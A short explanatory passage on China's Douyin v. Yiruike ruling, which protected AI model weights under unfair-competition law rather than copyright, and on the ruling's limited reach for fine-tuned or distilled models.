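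Douyin had to prove more than copying, because the court held that the model was protected by China's law against unfair competition, not by copyright. Douyin also had to show a competitive interest worth protecting, which the court found in the resources it had invested and the commercial advantage the model gave it. The court also found that Yiruike had violated recognised business ethics, disrupted competition and harmed consumers' long-term interests. The EU's IP Helpdesk (2025) adds that the copied model had served as a substitute for the original.

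In September 2025, China's Supreme People's Court included the Douyin ruling, which concerned AI model weights, in its list of typical unfair-competition cases, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). Such lists are meant to help Chinese courts apply the law consistently. The ruling is most useful to an owner who can obtain the suspect's model file and finds the weights almost unchanged. It offers less guidance on a model whose weights have changed substantially during further training, and even less on a student model distilled from the original.
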